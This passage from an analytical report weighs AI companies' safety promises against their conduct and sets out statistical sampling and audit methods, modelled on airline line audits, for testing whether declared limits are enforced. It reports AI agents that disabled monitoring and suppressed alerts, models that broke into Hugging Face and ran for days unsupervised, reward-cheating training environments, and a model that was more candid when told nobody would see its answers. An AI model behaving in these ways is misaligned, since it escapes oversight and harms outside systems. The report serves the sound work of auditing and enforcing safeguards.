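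METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the reviewers. This access should help METR establish what Anthropic believed about the network and who was supposed to check it. Irregular's side of the misunderstanding may be harder to determine, because the agreement is with Anthropic and Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

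## Company safety commitments compared with company conduct

AI companies also promise to test models before release, protect them from theft, or stop development if a model becomes too dangerous. The company's own staff usually decide whether to enforce such a promise. Few outsiders get the kind of access that METR negotiated with Anthropic, so most can only compare a company's promises with what it has published.

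### Scores from public evidence

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point for each indicator that a document showed the company had met.

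OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with 13%, equivalent to 4. The average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On that commitment they averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero could mean that a company's documents fell short or that the researchers found none. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. They also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights, and a company with excellent but secret protection would get the same zero as a company with no protection. The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check this commitment, but weak evidence that companies broke it.

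High scores can also be misleading, because a company earned points for documenting a control whether or not it worked. Anthropic's 2025 report on its biological-weapons filters would have earned the company points under this kind of scoring while the filters were off on the contractors' platforms.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead of a checklist. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent nine companies a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

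| Company | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, but not answering must also have lowered their scores somewhat, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator, whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, measures its opinions more than its conduct.

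Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release weights openly, since customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about product controls, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a full safety framework.

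OpenAI's 83% score and C grade are compatible because Wang and colleagues checked whether the company had documented fairly modest promises, while the institute's panel graded it against an absolute standard of safety. Neither assessment measured how often a company's controls worked in operation.

### Promises too vague to break

A *safety framework* is a company's policy on catastrophic risks, describing which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 of these documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could score 51% by copying the best practice of its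 peers on every criterion.

These scores cover only the companies' written commitments, many of which are hard to hold them to. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Suppose a company promises that it "may consider a pause, as appropriate, if risks become severe", and then continues development. A critic would have to show that the risks were severe and that a pause was appropriate. Even then, the company could reply that it had considered one. If the company had instead promised not to release any model that failed more than 5% of a named test, the test result would show whether a release broke that promise.

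xAI did make a promise with a number in it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes a rule in xAI's August 2025 framework against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply because this model was for coding. The number made the conflict obvious within a week, but xAI could still dispute which models the rule covered.

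Critics can catch a company breaking a precise promise much more easily than a vague one. Ranking companies by their known breaches would therefore tend to favour those with the vaguest frameworks.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required at that level, according to Nolan's Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

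The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity ability. These include, "for large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The column sets no other condition. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI rated the model High and therefore needed these safeguards before its staff used the model widely.

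OpenAI bases its reading on the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model could get past sandboxes and monitoring if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI says it intended the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

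OpenAI's reading plausibly explains why it wrote the requirement, but the text better supports the Midas Project's reading. A second table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add very little.

OpenAI's case depends heavily on the model lacking long-range autonomy, because the company effectively conceded that it didn't have the safeguards. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in the system card that this monitoring was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

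OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, and it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would probably have been necessary even on its own reading. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of security analysis, which doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it but makes it harder to rule out.

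OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed its judgment about autonomy. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

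Some experts went further and argued that the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough to meet the first criterion. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, a term the table doesn't define. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold.

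### When the Mythos discussion was due

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, when the company "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed that report's analysis. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published the model's risk analysis the same day in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

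By then some outside companies already had the model. Smith, in *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP*, a largely AI-generated summary of the dispute, quotes Anthropic's statement that many of its launch partners had used Mythos "for several weeks". These partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the discussion was due when they got access. The answer depends on what "publicly" means:

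| What counts as public deployment | When the discussion was due |
|---|---|
| Anybody outside Anthropic can use the model | Several weeks before 7 April |
| A wider group of about 40 more organisations can use it | When they got access, possibly 7 April |
| The general public can use it | Not yet |

The best evidence of a breach comes from Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos cited this requirement when explaining the company's April publication, although the general public still could not use the model. Anthropic seemed to count a limited release as a public one. If so, it is hard to see why a release to 40 additional organisations would count as public when a release to some of the world's largest technology companies did not.

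A commenter who doesn't work at Anthropic defended the company, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and that the passage in the system card may have been left over from a plan for a general release. That is plausible, but it would mean that the policy had no rule for a limited release to outside companies. Another commenter was tired of the claim that people had misunderstood Anthropic's commitments, and thought the company should stop making ambiguous ones.

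The policy also required Anthropic to publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days for an internal model that it determined to pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published. It described the overall risk in one category as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Reasonable readers could disagree about whether that is significant.

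The LessWrong post also identifies a more serious defect. The policy set no date by which Anthropic had to determine whether a model qualified, so the company could postpone the deadline by deciding late. The author concludes that Anthropic probably missed the first deadline and that nobody can tell whether it missed the second. Both conclusions seem right, although the evidence for the first is a single passage in the system card.

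The delay probably did little harm, and the author calls much of the argument nitpicking. But the author worries that a company that can't follow a simple checklist may also fail at harder decisions made under the same time pressure. Anthropic could have avoided both disputes by defining "publicly deploy" and counting the 30 days from the first day of internal use.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

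Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model reached a specified dangerous ability and Anthropic could not provide the matching safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0. Comparing its later conduct with the current policy therefore won't reveal a broken promise to pause, just as an inspector at Alaska Airlines could have found that the greasing schedule matched the rule then in force.

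Unlike the airline, Anthropic made its change in a single public step and explained it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

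Karnofsky makes a good argument that if finding a dangerous ability would set a company back by months, everybody who interprets the tests has a reason to find the model harmless. OpenAI's treatment of long-range autonomy shows how much room an uncertain test leaves for that incentive to affect the interpretation. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party wiki page, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts more emphasis on overall risk assessments and requires regular risk reports. A company may write more candid reports when a bad finding doesn't automatically stop its work. Anthropic disclosed the missing biological-weapons filters in one of these reports, though it might have done so under the old policy too.

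However, removing the pause also removes the main action that a candid report could trigger. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers say that changing the standards has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If each company would pause only after the other three had, all four could continue indefinitely without breaking a pledge.

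Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors in expensive models would not tolerate a pause. Anthropic dropped its commitment 19 months later. Kaplan's explanation closely fits their prediction and suggests that a voluntary promise to pause is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company most.

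### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

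SB 53 makes companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding but does not specify what they should contain. Johnston describes the requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", being honest about it and changing it as needed. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, which Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On Gallagher's account, this vaguer framework is legally binding, while Anthropic's detailed policy is not. The wiki page, however, lists the detailed policy as part of the compliance framework, which could give the policy's promises more legal force.

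The maximum fine of 1 million dollars is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly 20 billion dollars, and at that rate the company would take in the amount of the fine in about 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its commitments might hurt it more.

The policy writer Dean Ball argues that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. Gallagher would like a system similar to US accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit.

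Enforcement has so far focused on OpenAI. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation into the Midas Project's allegation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

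SB 53 may have been of little use to the investigators. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in, possibly because the damage was far below the catastrophic level. Failing to follow a published framework could still violate the law, so the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards remains relevant.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and calls its safety promises deceptive. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI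 give up any profits from the alleged practices. No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The safeguards in dispute in February were meant to prevent such behaviour. The disclosure weakens any suggestion that the requirement was a technicality, though it doesn't settle what the framework's wording meant.

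OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks.

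## How often declared limits go unenforced, and how to find out

California's lawsuit may establish whether OpenAI kept its promises, but it won't show how often declared limits fail in general. The seven AI cases can't show that either, because they differ in almost every respect.

| Limit | Declared in | Enforced at | Coverage | Length of gap | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of an agent | 69 program files | Start of each attempt | New attempts, not the one under way | Not reported | Developers examined their own harness |
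| Agents' spending (63 overruns) | Settings, if anywhere | Often between calls | Varied; some caps missed retries or parallel agents | Rarely reported | Users had already paid |
| Freeze on changes at Replit | Chat with the agent | Nowhere | None | As long as the freeze | Records were missing |
| Approval of risky actions in Claude Code | Permission prompts | The user's click | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Unknown | Planted commands |
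| Biological-weapons filters | Safeguards report | Anthropic's servers | None on contractors' platforms | 11 months | Unclear; possibly the inquiry into a stolen key |
| No internet during hacking tests | Prompt | Network settings | None in seven known runs | At least January to July 2026 | Search after OpenAI's incident |
| Company safety promises | Published policies | Decisions by company staff | Outsiders can't tell | Disputed | Outsiders compared documents |

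Only the approval gap came to light because somebody planted forbidden actions and counted how many got through.

### Why there is no general rate

Each of these cases became known because a limit failed, so the table contains no limits that held. Khan's catalogue of overspending also relies on public GitHub reports, so it leaves out closed-source platforms.

The cases are also measured in different units, so an average of their numbers would be meaningless. The biological-weapons gap can be counted as one misused setting, 50,000 people or 133 million exchanges. The approval figure is a count of testers, and the scores for company promises are based on what companies have documented.

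Gaps that do no visible harm mostly go unreported. Bhardwaj and colleagues found one in their harness's log. Each entry was supposed to include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that anyone checking the log could detect later edits. They had proved mathematically that this would work, but the software omitted the codes for four releases before anyone noticed. Missing codes cause no incident unless someone tampers with the log, so most developers would probably have fixed the fault without publishing it. Unreported gaps make the problem look rarer than it is, while collecting only failures makes it look more common, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

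No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn a representative sample of declared limits and tested whether each one held. The closest is probably *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool indefinitely. The researchers' scanner found 340 suspicious loops, and filtering with a language model left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed those and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In a sample assistant from Nvidia, for example, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of tries.

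Those 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total, but this is not the rate at which declared limits fail, because the researchers looked for loops that lacked an effective limit, whether or not anybody had declared one. They also read the code without running it, so they counted any limit that looked effective as effective. The scan would probably have passed Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness, because its cap on attempts worked even though its time limit didn't. The scan also covered only one type of limit, in public Python code.

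Surveys by companies that sell security products deserve even less weight, because managers can report only the gaps that somebody noticed and the vendor benefits from a high number. A "yes" to a question such as "Has an agent ever exceeded its permissions?" could also mean anything from one harmless slip to a deleted database. Forecasts don't measure how often limits go unenforced either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a projection by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, partly because of costs and inadequate risk controls. That may be a good reason to want spending limits, but the projection involved no test of whether any limit works.

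### Testing a random sample

An organisation can measure its own rate without waiting for a general one. Suppose a company has 40 limits and 30 channels through which people or agents use its models, including internal tools and contractors' platforms. If every limit should apply on every channel, there are 1,200 combinations to check. The company could test a sample of them as follows:

1. List the limits in its policies, contracts, configuration files and instructions to agents.
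2. List the channels from the records of the computers that run the models.
3. Write down every combination of limit and channel where the limit should apply.
4. Have a computer draw 60 combinations at random, so that nobody can choose the convenient ones.
5. Try a harmless version of the forbidden action on each, and check whether it took effect.

A company could test whether a limit is enforced by attempting a harmless action that the limit forbids, such as deleting a dummy record, spending past a temporary cap of one cent, or loading a public web page from a machine that is supposed to be offline. To test a content filter, the company could configure it to block a meaningless phrase and then send that phrase. This would show whether the filter runs on the channel used, though not how well it recognises dangerous text.

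Where possible, the tester should send the action directly to the enforcement point. An agent's refusal to delete a dummy record doesn't show whether the database's permissions would have blocked the deletion. Limits that rely on a model or a person need repeated tests because they can hold once and fail the next time. For human approval, the tester should also vary the time of day and the length of the session. The blog Hyrax notes that in Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier's block rate stayed flat over a session, while people's rate fell.

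Testers have to record what stopped an action as well as whether it stopped, because a limit other than the one being tested may have blocked it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' overrunning program, for example, eventually stopped only because of a different limit.

The tester also has to confirm that the attempt happened. In another of Bhardwaj and colleagues' programs, the agent never ran because the harness withheld a setting it needed to start, yet the log showed it using up all its attempts and failing. A forbidden action that never reaches the enforcement point looks just like one that the limit blocked, so "no attempt" needs its own category. Combinations in that category must stay in the count until somebody tests them properly. An early version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' measuring software silently left 24 programs out of all the totals.

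### What 60 tests can establish

Suppose all 60 forbidden actions fail, as they should. If the true share of unenforced combinations is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this upper limit.

Five percent of 1,200 is 60, so there could still be dozens of gaps even if every test passes. If the true share were 1%, or 12 gaps, the company would have a 55% chance of finding none. Lowering the upper bound to about 1% would take around 300 tests without a failure.

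Now suppose that 9 of the 60 actions go through. The best estimate is 9/60, or 15%, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 60, the interval is (0.182 ± 0.096)/1.064, or about 8% to 26%. The company probably has between 100 and 310 unenforced combinations, and even the lower number would justify a serious search.

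The interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for a poor choice of tests. For Bhardwaj and colleagues' checkers, the upper bound on the rate of wrongly accepted files was 2.2% for the familiar kinds of damage, while the interval for the new kind was 14% to 35%. Testing 1,000 more files with the familiar kinds of damage would not have revealed this higher rate.

The formula also assumes that the company draws each combination separately. Testing ten limits on each of six channels saves setup time, but if one faulty setting can switch off every limit on a channel, the company may learn little more from those 60 tests than from six.

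### Weighting by activity

The 15% figure counts every combination equally, although some channels carry far more activity than others. Suppose the company instead runs 20 tests on each of three groups of channels and again gets 9 failures:

| Channels | Share of all actions | Failures in 20 tests | Contribution to weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public products | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Internal tools | 9% | 2 | 0.9% |
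| Contractors' platforms | 1% | 7 | 0.35% |

Weighted by activity, the failure rate is 1.25% instead of 15%. If the contractors' platforms handled 90% of the actions and the public products 1%, the same test results would give a weighted failure rate of 32.4%.

The low figure is also uncertain, because zero failures in 20 tests of the public products is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Those products carry 90% of the activity, so they alone could add more than 12 percentage points to the overall rate. The company should run most of its tests where most of the activity is, with a minimum number for every group.

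The weighted rate is better for estimating how many accidents to expect in ordinary work, but it is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the 1% of activity where the filters are off.

Retries can also increase the chance that defective work gets through. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if a checker wrongly accepts defective work with probability α, and an agent submits defective work *m* times, the chance that the checker accepts at least one submission is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. With a 5% error rate and ten tries, that chance is about 40%. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. A fixed rule will block an identical command every time, but an agent that changes its approach after each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

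### How airlines observe ordinary flights

Planted tests show whether a control can stop a forbidden action, but not what people and agents normally do. Airlines have a good method for observing this, the *line operations safety audit* (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat during a scheduled flight and records the difficulties the crew faces, the mistakes they make and how they handle both. *AC 120-90* (2006), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, compares the audit to an annual physical.

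The method grew out of a University of Texas project in the 1990s that put observers on 480 Delta flights to see whether pilots used their teamwork training. In *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) date the first audit in the method's later form to 1996 at Continental Airlines, which used the findings to set targets for improvement.

Crews can decline to take part, and the airline can't punish them for what the observer sees. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit jointly, and the airline reports the results to its pilots. The Air Force Safety Center, which runs similar audits, keeps names and flight numbers out of the records and forbids observers from interviewing crews afterwards.

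*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines by 2013. On 49% of flights, the observer saw the crew intentionally depart from a procedure at least once. Typical examples were running a checklist from memory or leaving out an altitude callout. About 4% of flights had an unstable approach, for instance because the aircraft was descending too fast near the ground. Crews abandoned only 3% of those approaches. Another 87% ended in uneventful landings, and in the remaining 10% the aircraft landed long, short or well off the centreline.

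Flights without an intentional departure from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The crews faced about the same number of outside difficulties, so harder flights don't seem to explain the difference. This is evidence against assuming that departures from procedure are usually skilful adaptations, though it doesn't prove that skipping a checklist causes other errors, since a careless crew may do both.

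The archive covers only airlines that arranged an audit, so the 49% is not a rate for all airlines. It could also be too low, since crews may behave better in front of an observer, although some openly discussed breaking procedures. Observers also have to infer intent. They record several missed callouts of the same kind as one intentional departure, which James Klinect, head of the organisation that keeps the archive, concedes is "not perfect".

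Differences between airlines are probably more useful than the average. At some, fewer than 1% of flights had an unstable approach. Those airlines typically required crews to stabilise the aircraft by 1,500 feet and talked to pilots afterwards about what had gone wrong.

An airline can begin with fewer than 150 observations. Flight Safety Foundation describes two audits at IranAir, of 132 and 126 flights. The airline's Fokker 100s made about half of its flights and received about half of the observations, but every fleet got at least ten. Ten observations are enough to reveal common problems but can't rule out rarer ones, because ten flights without a particular error are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

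### An equivalent for AI agents

An AI version would draw ordinary agent sessions at random and have trained observers examine them from start to finish, which would require complete records. Anthropic says it can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but has to analyse actions in isolation in its API traffic. The observers would also need to know which limits applied to each session, or they couldn't recognise a departure from them.

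People who supervise agents would need the same protection as pilots. If developers could lose a bonus for clicking "approve" without reading, the audit would mostly measure how they behave when their bonus is at risk. The organisation should remove names before managers see the results and let staff help design the audit.

Observers should rely on what an agent did, not on its account of it. Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about the package the model had published, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Sampling ordinary work also avoids a problem with staged tests, where a model may notice signs that the situation is artificial.

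Sampling runs at random is a poor way to find rare, serious incidents. If Anthropic had drawn 300 runs from the 141,006 in its July review, the chance of including any of the six that broke into outside systems would have been about 1.3%. But an observer who checked whether the network was closed could have noticed the underlying fault in a run that caused no harm. The audit should therefore record conditions, such as open connections and missing logs, as well as harmful actions.

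Somebody must also have time to act on the findings. According to Werfelman, Klinect told a 2013 air safety conference that airlines often hand LOSA data to departments busy with the latest crisis, and he recommended a separate review board of mainly working pilots. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by sending the results to engineers about to release a model.

### Internal tests and outside audits

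An organisation's own staff can test its limits cheaply and often, but they may miss the same problems as the people who built the controls. Bhardwaj and colleagues' test software damaged only the files that agents worked on, so it could not have exposed the faults that two outside AI agents found in the harness.

Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a section of the company's draft August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Among other things, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This is a promising way to compare documents with practice, but the model was reviewing its own developer's assessment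 of models like itself, and Anthropic chose what the model could see.

Outside audits reduce that conflict of interest, but they vary greatly in depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What it could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
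| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Basic failures in one system's safeguards | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
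| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible.

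An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. The auditor would have tested the filters through the API, where they worked, and largely accepted the company's description of everything else. An AAL-2 auditor could have found the gap, but only by examining the contractors' platforms. Auditors at this level assume that the areas they sample are representative. That assumption would be much safer if they drew channels at random from a complete list. AAL-3 auditors would have the authority to examine any system, but someone would still have to think of checking the contractors' platforms.

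An audit can miss an unenforced control that falls outside its scope. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. The biological filters were still off on the contractors' platforms when Anthropic issued that report, but the section METR reviewed did not cover them.

Most of the gaps in the seven cases look like mistakes, not fraud, so companies don't need to wait for audits that can detect determined deception. A company could sensibly run planted tests continuously while an outside auditor checks the list of channels, draws a fresh sample and repeats some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A gap that opens at a random time will last six months on average before the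 next test if the company tests each combination once a year, and about two weeks if it tests monthly.

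## How the gap opens and widens

Most of the gaps in these cases arose in one of five ways. Sometimes nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop an action, or the organisation added a channel that the limit didn't cover. Sometimes an exemption spread or outlived its purpose. In other cases, people relaxed a check after a long stretch without trouble, or the organisation rewrote the rule to fit what it was already doing. The right fix depends on how the gap arose. For example, an expiry date on exemptions won't fix a spending cap that no code checks.

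### Sorting the cases

| Case | Route that fits best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit in 69 agent programs | Never connected during an attempt | Strong; the developers traced it in their own code |
| Freeze at Replit | Never connected | Strong; the database accepted the command |
| Spending overruns | Mostly never connected | Moderate; bug reports rarely show whether a cap once worked |
| Tests declared offline | Possibly never connected | Weak; neither company has explained the misunderstanding |
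| Biological-weapons filters | Exemption | Strong on the flag, weak on how it reached contractors |
| Anthropic's helper agents that skipped permission checks | Exemption that outlived its purpose | Moderate; no monitoring record exists |
| Approval of agents' actions | Loosened practice, plus spreading exemptions | Moderate; other explanations remain |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Rewritten rule | Strong that the text changed, weak on why |

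The biological-weapons filters are the hardest case to classify. The filters missed the contractors' traffic because it carried a flag meant for internal use, so the gap was an exemption that covered the wrong people. The contractors' platforms must already have existed when the filters were introduced, because the gap dates from then, so this was not a control that missed a new channel. If an engineer extended the flag from employees to contractors, the exemption widened. If the platforms carried the flag from the start, nobody ever connected the filters to them, and the case belongs with the time limit.

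No case in the table is a clear example of a new channel. The closest evidence concerns Anthropic's training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Automated monitors flag tasks that reward cheating, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By spring 2026 Anthropic was building environments faster than this system could vet them. When the company stopped to check, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

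Bhardwaj and colleagues mention an agent that deleted an entire drive while clearing a project's cache in a mode that skips confirmation. They group this with the Replit freeze, as a limit with no enforcement point. The deletion is probably better described as an exemption, since a mode that skips confirmation implies another mode that asks for it.

Besides dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they may well have met the old one. Outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the wording to describe the danger better or because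 the old wording had become inconvenient.

OpenAI's project budgets fit none of the five routes. According to customers, the budgets once stopped requests, and then OpenAI deliberately turned them into alerts while still promising in its price list that they would stop requests.

### Drift, or a defect from the first day

According to drift theories, a limit was once followed, and then practice or the rule changed. The units Snook studied followed the written rules before adapting them, and the jackscrew's greasing interval began at 300 to 350 hours.

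In three of the AI cases, there is no evidence that the limit ever held. As far as anyone has reported, Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness had never used the declared time limit to stop an attempt in progress, Anthropic's filters had never run on the contractors' platforms, and Replit had never been able to enforce a freeze. Reason's concept of latent conditions fits these cases much better than drift does.

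Snook's account may or may not explain the offline tests. It would fit if Anthropic and Irregular had both once checked the network and gradually stopped, each trusting the other to do it. But neither company has said when the network was last closed, or whether it ever was.

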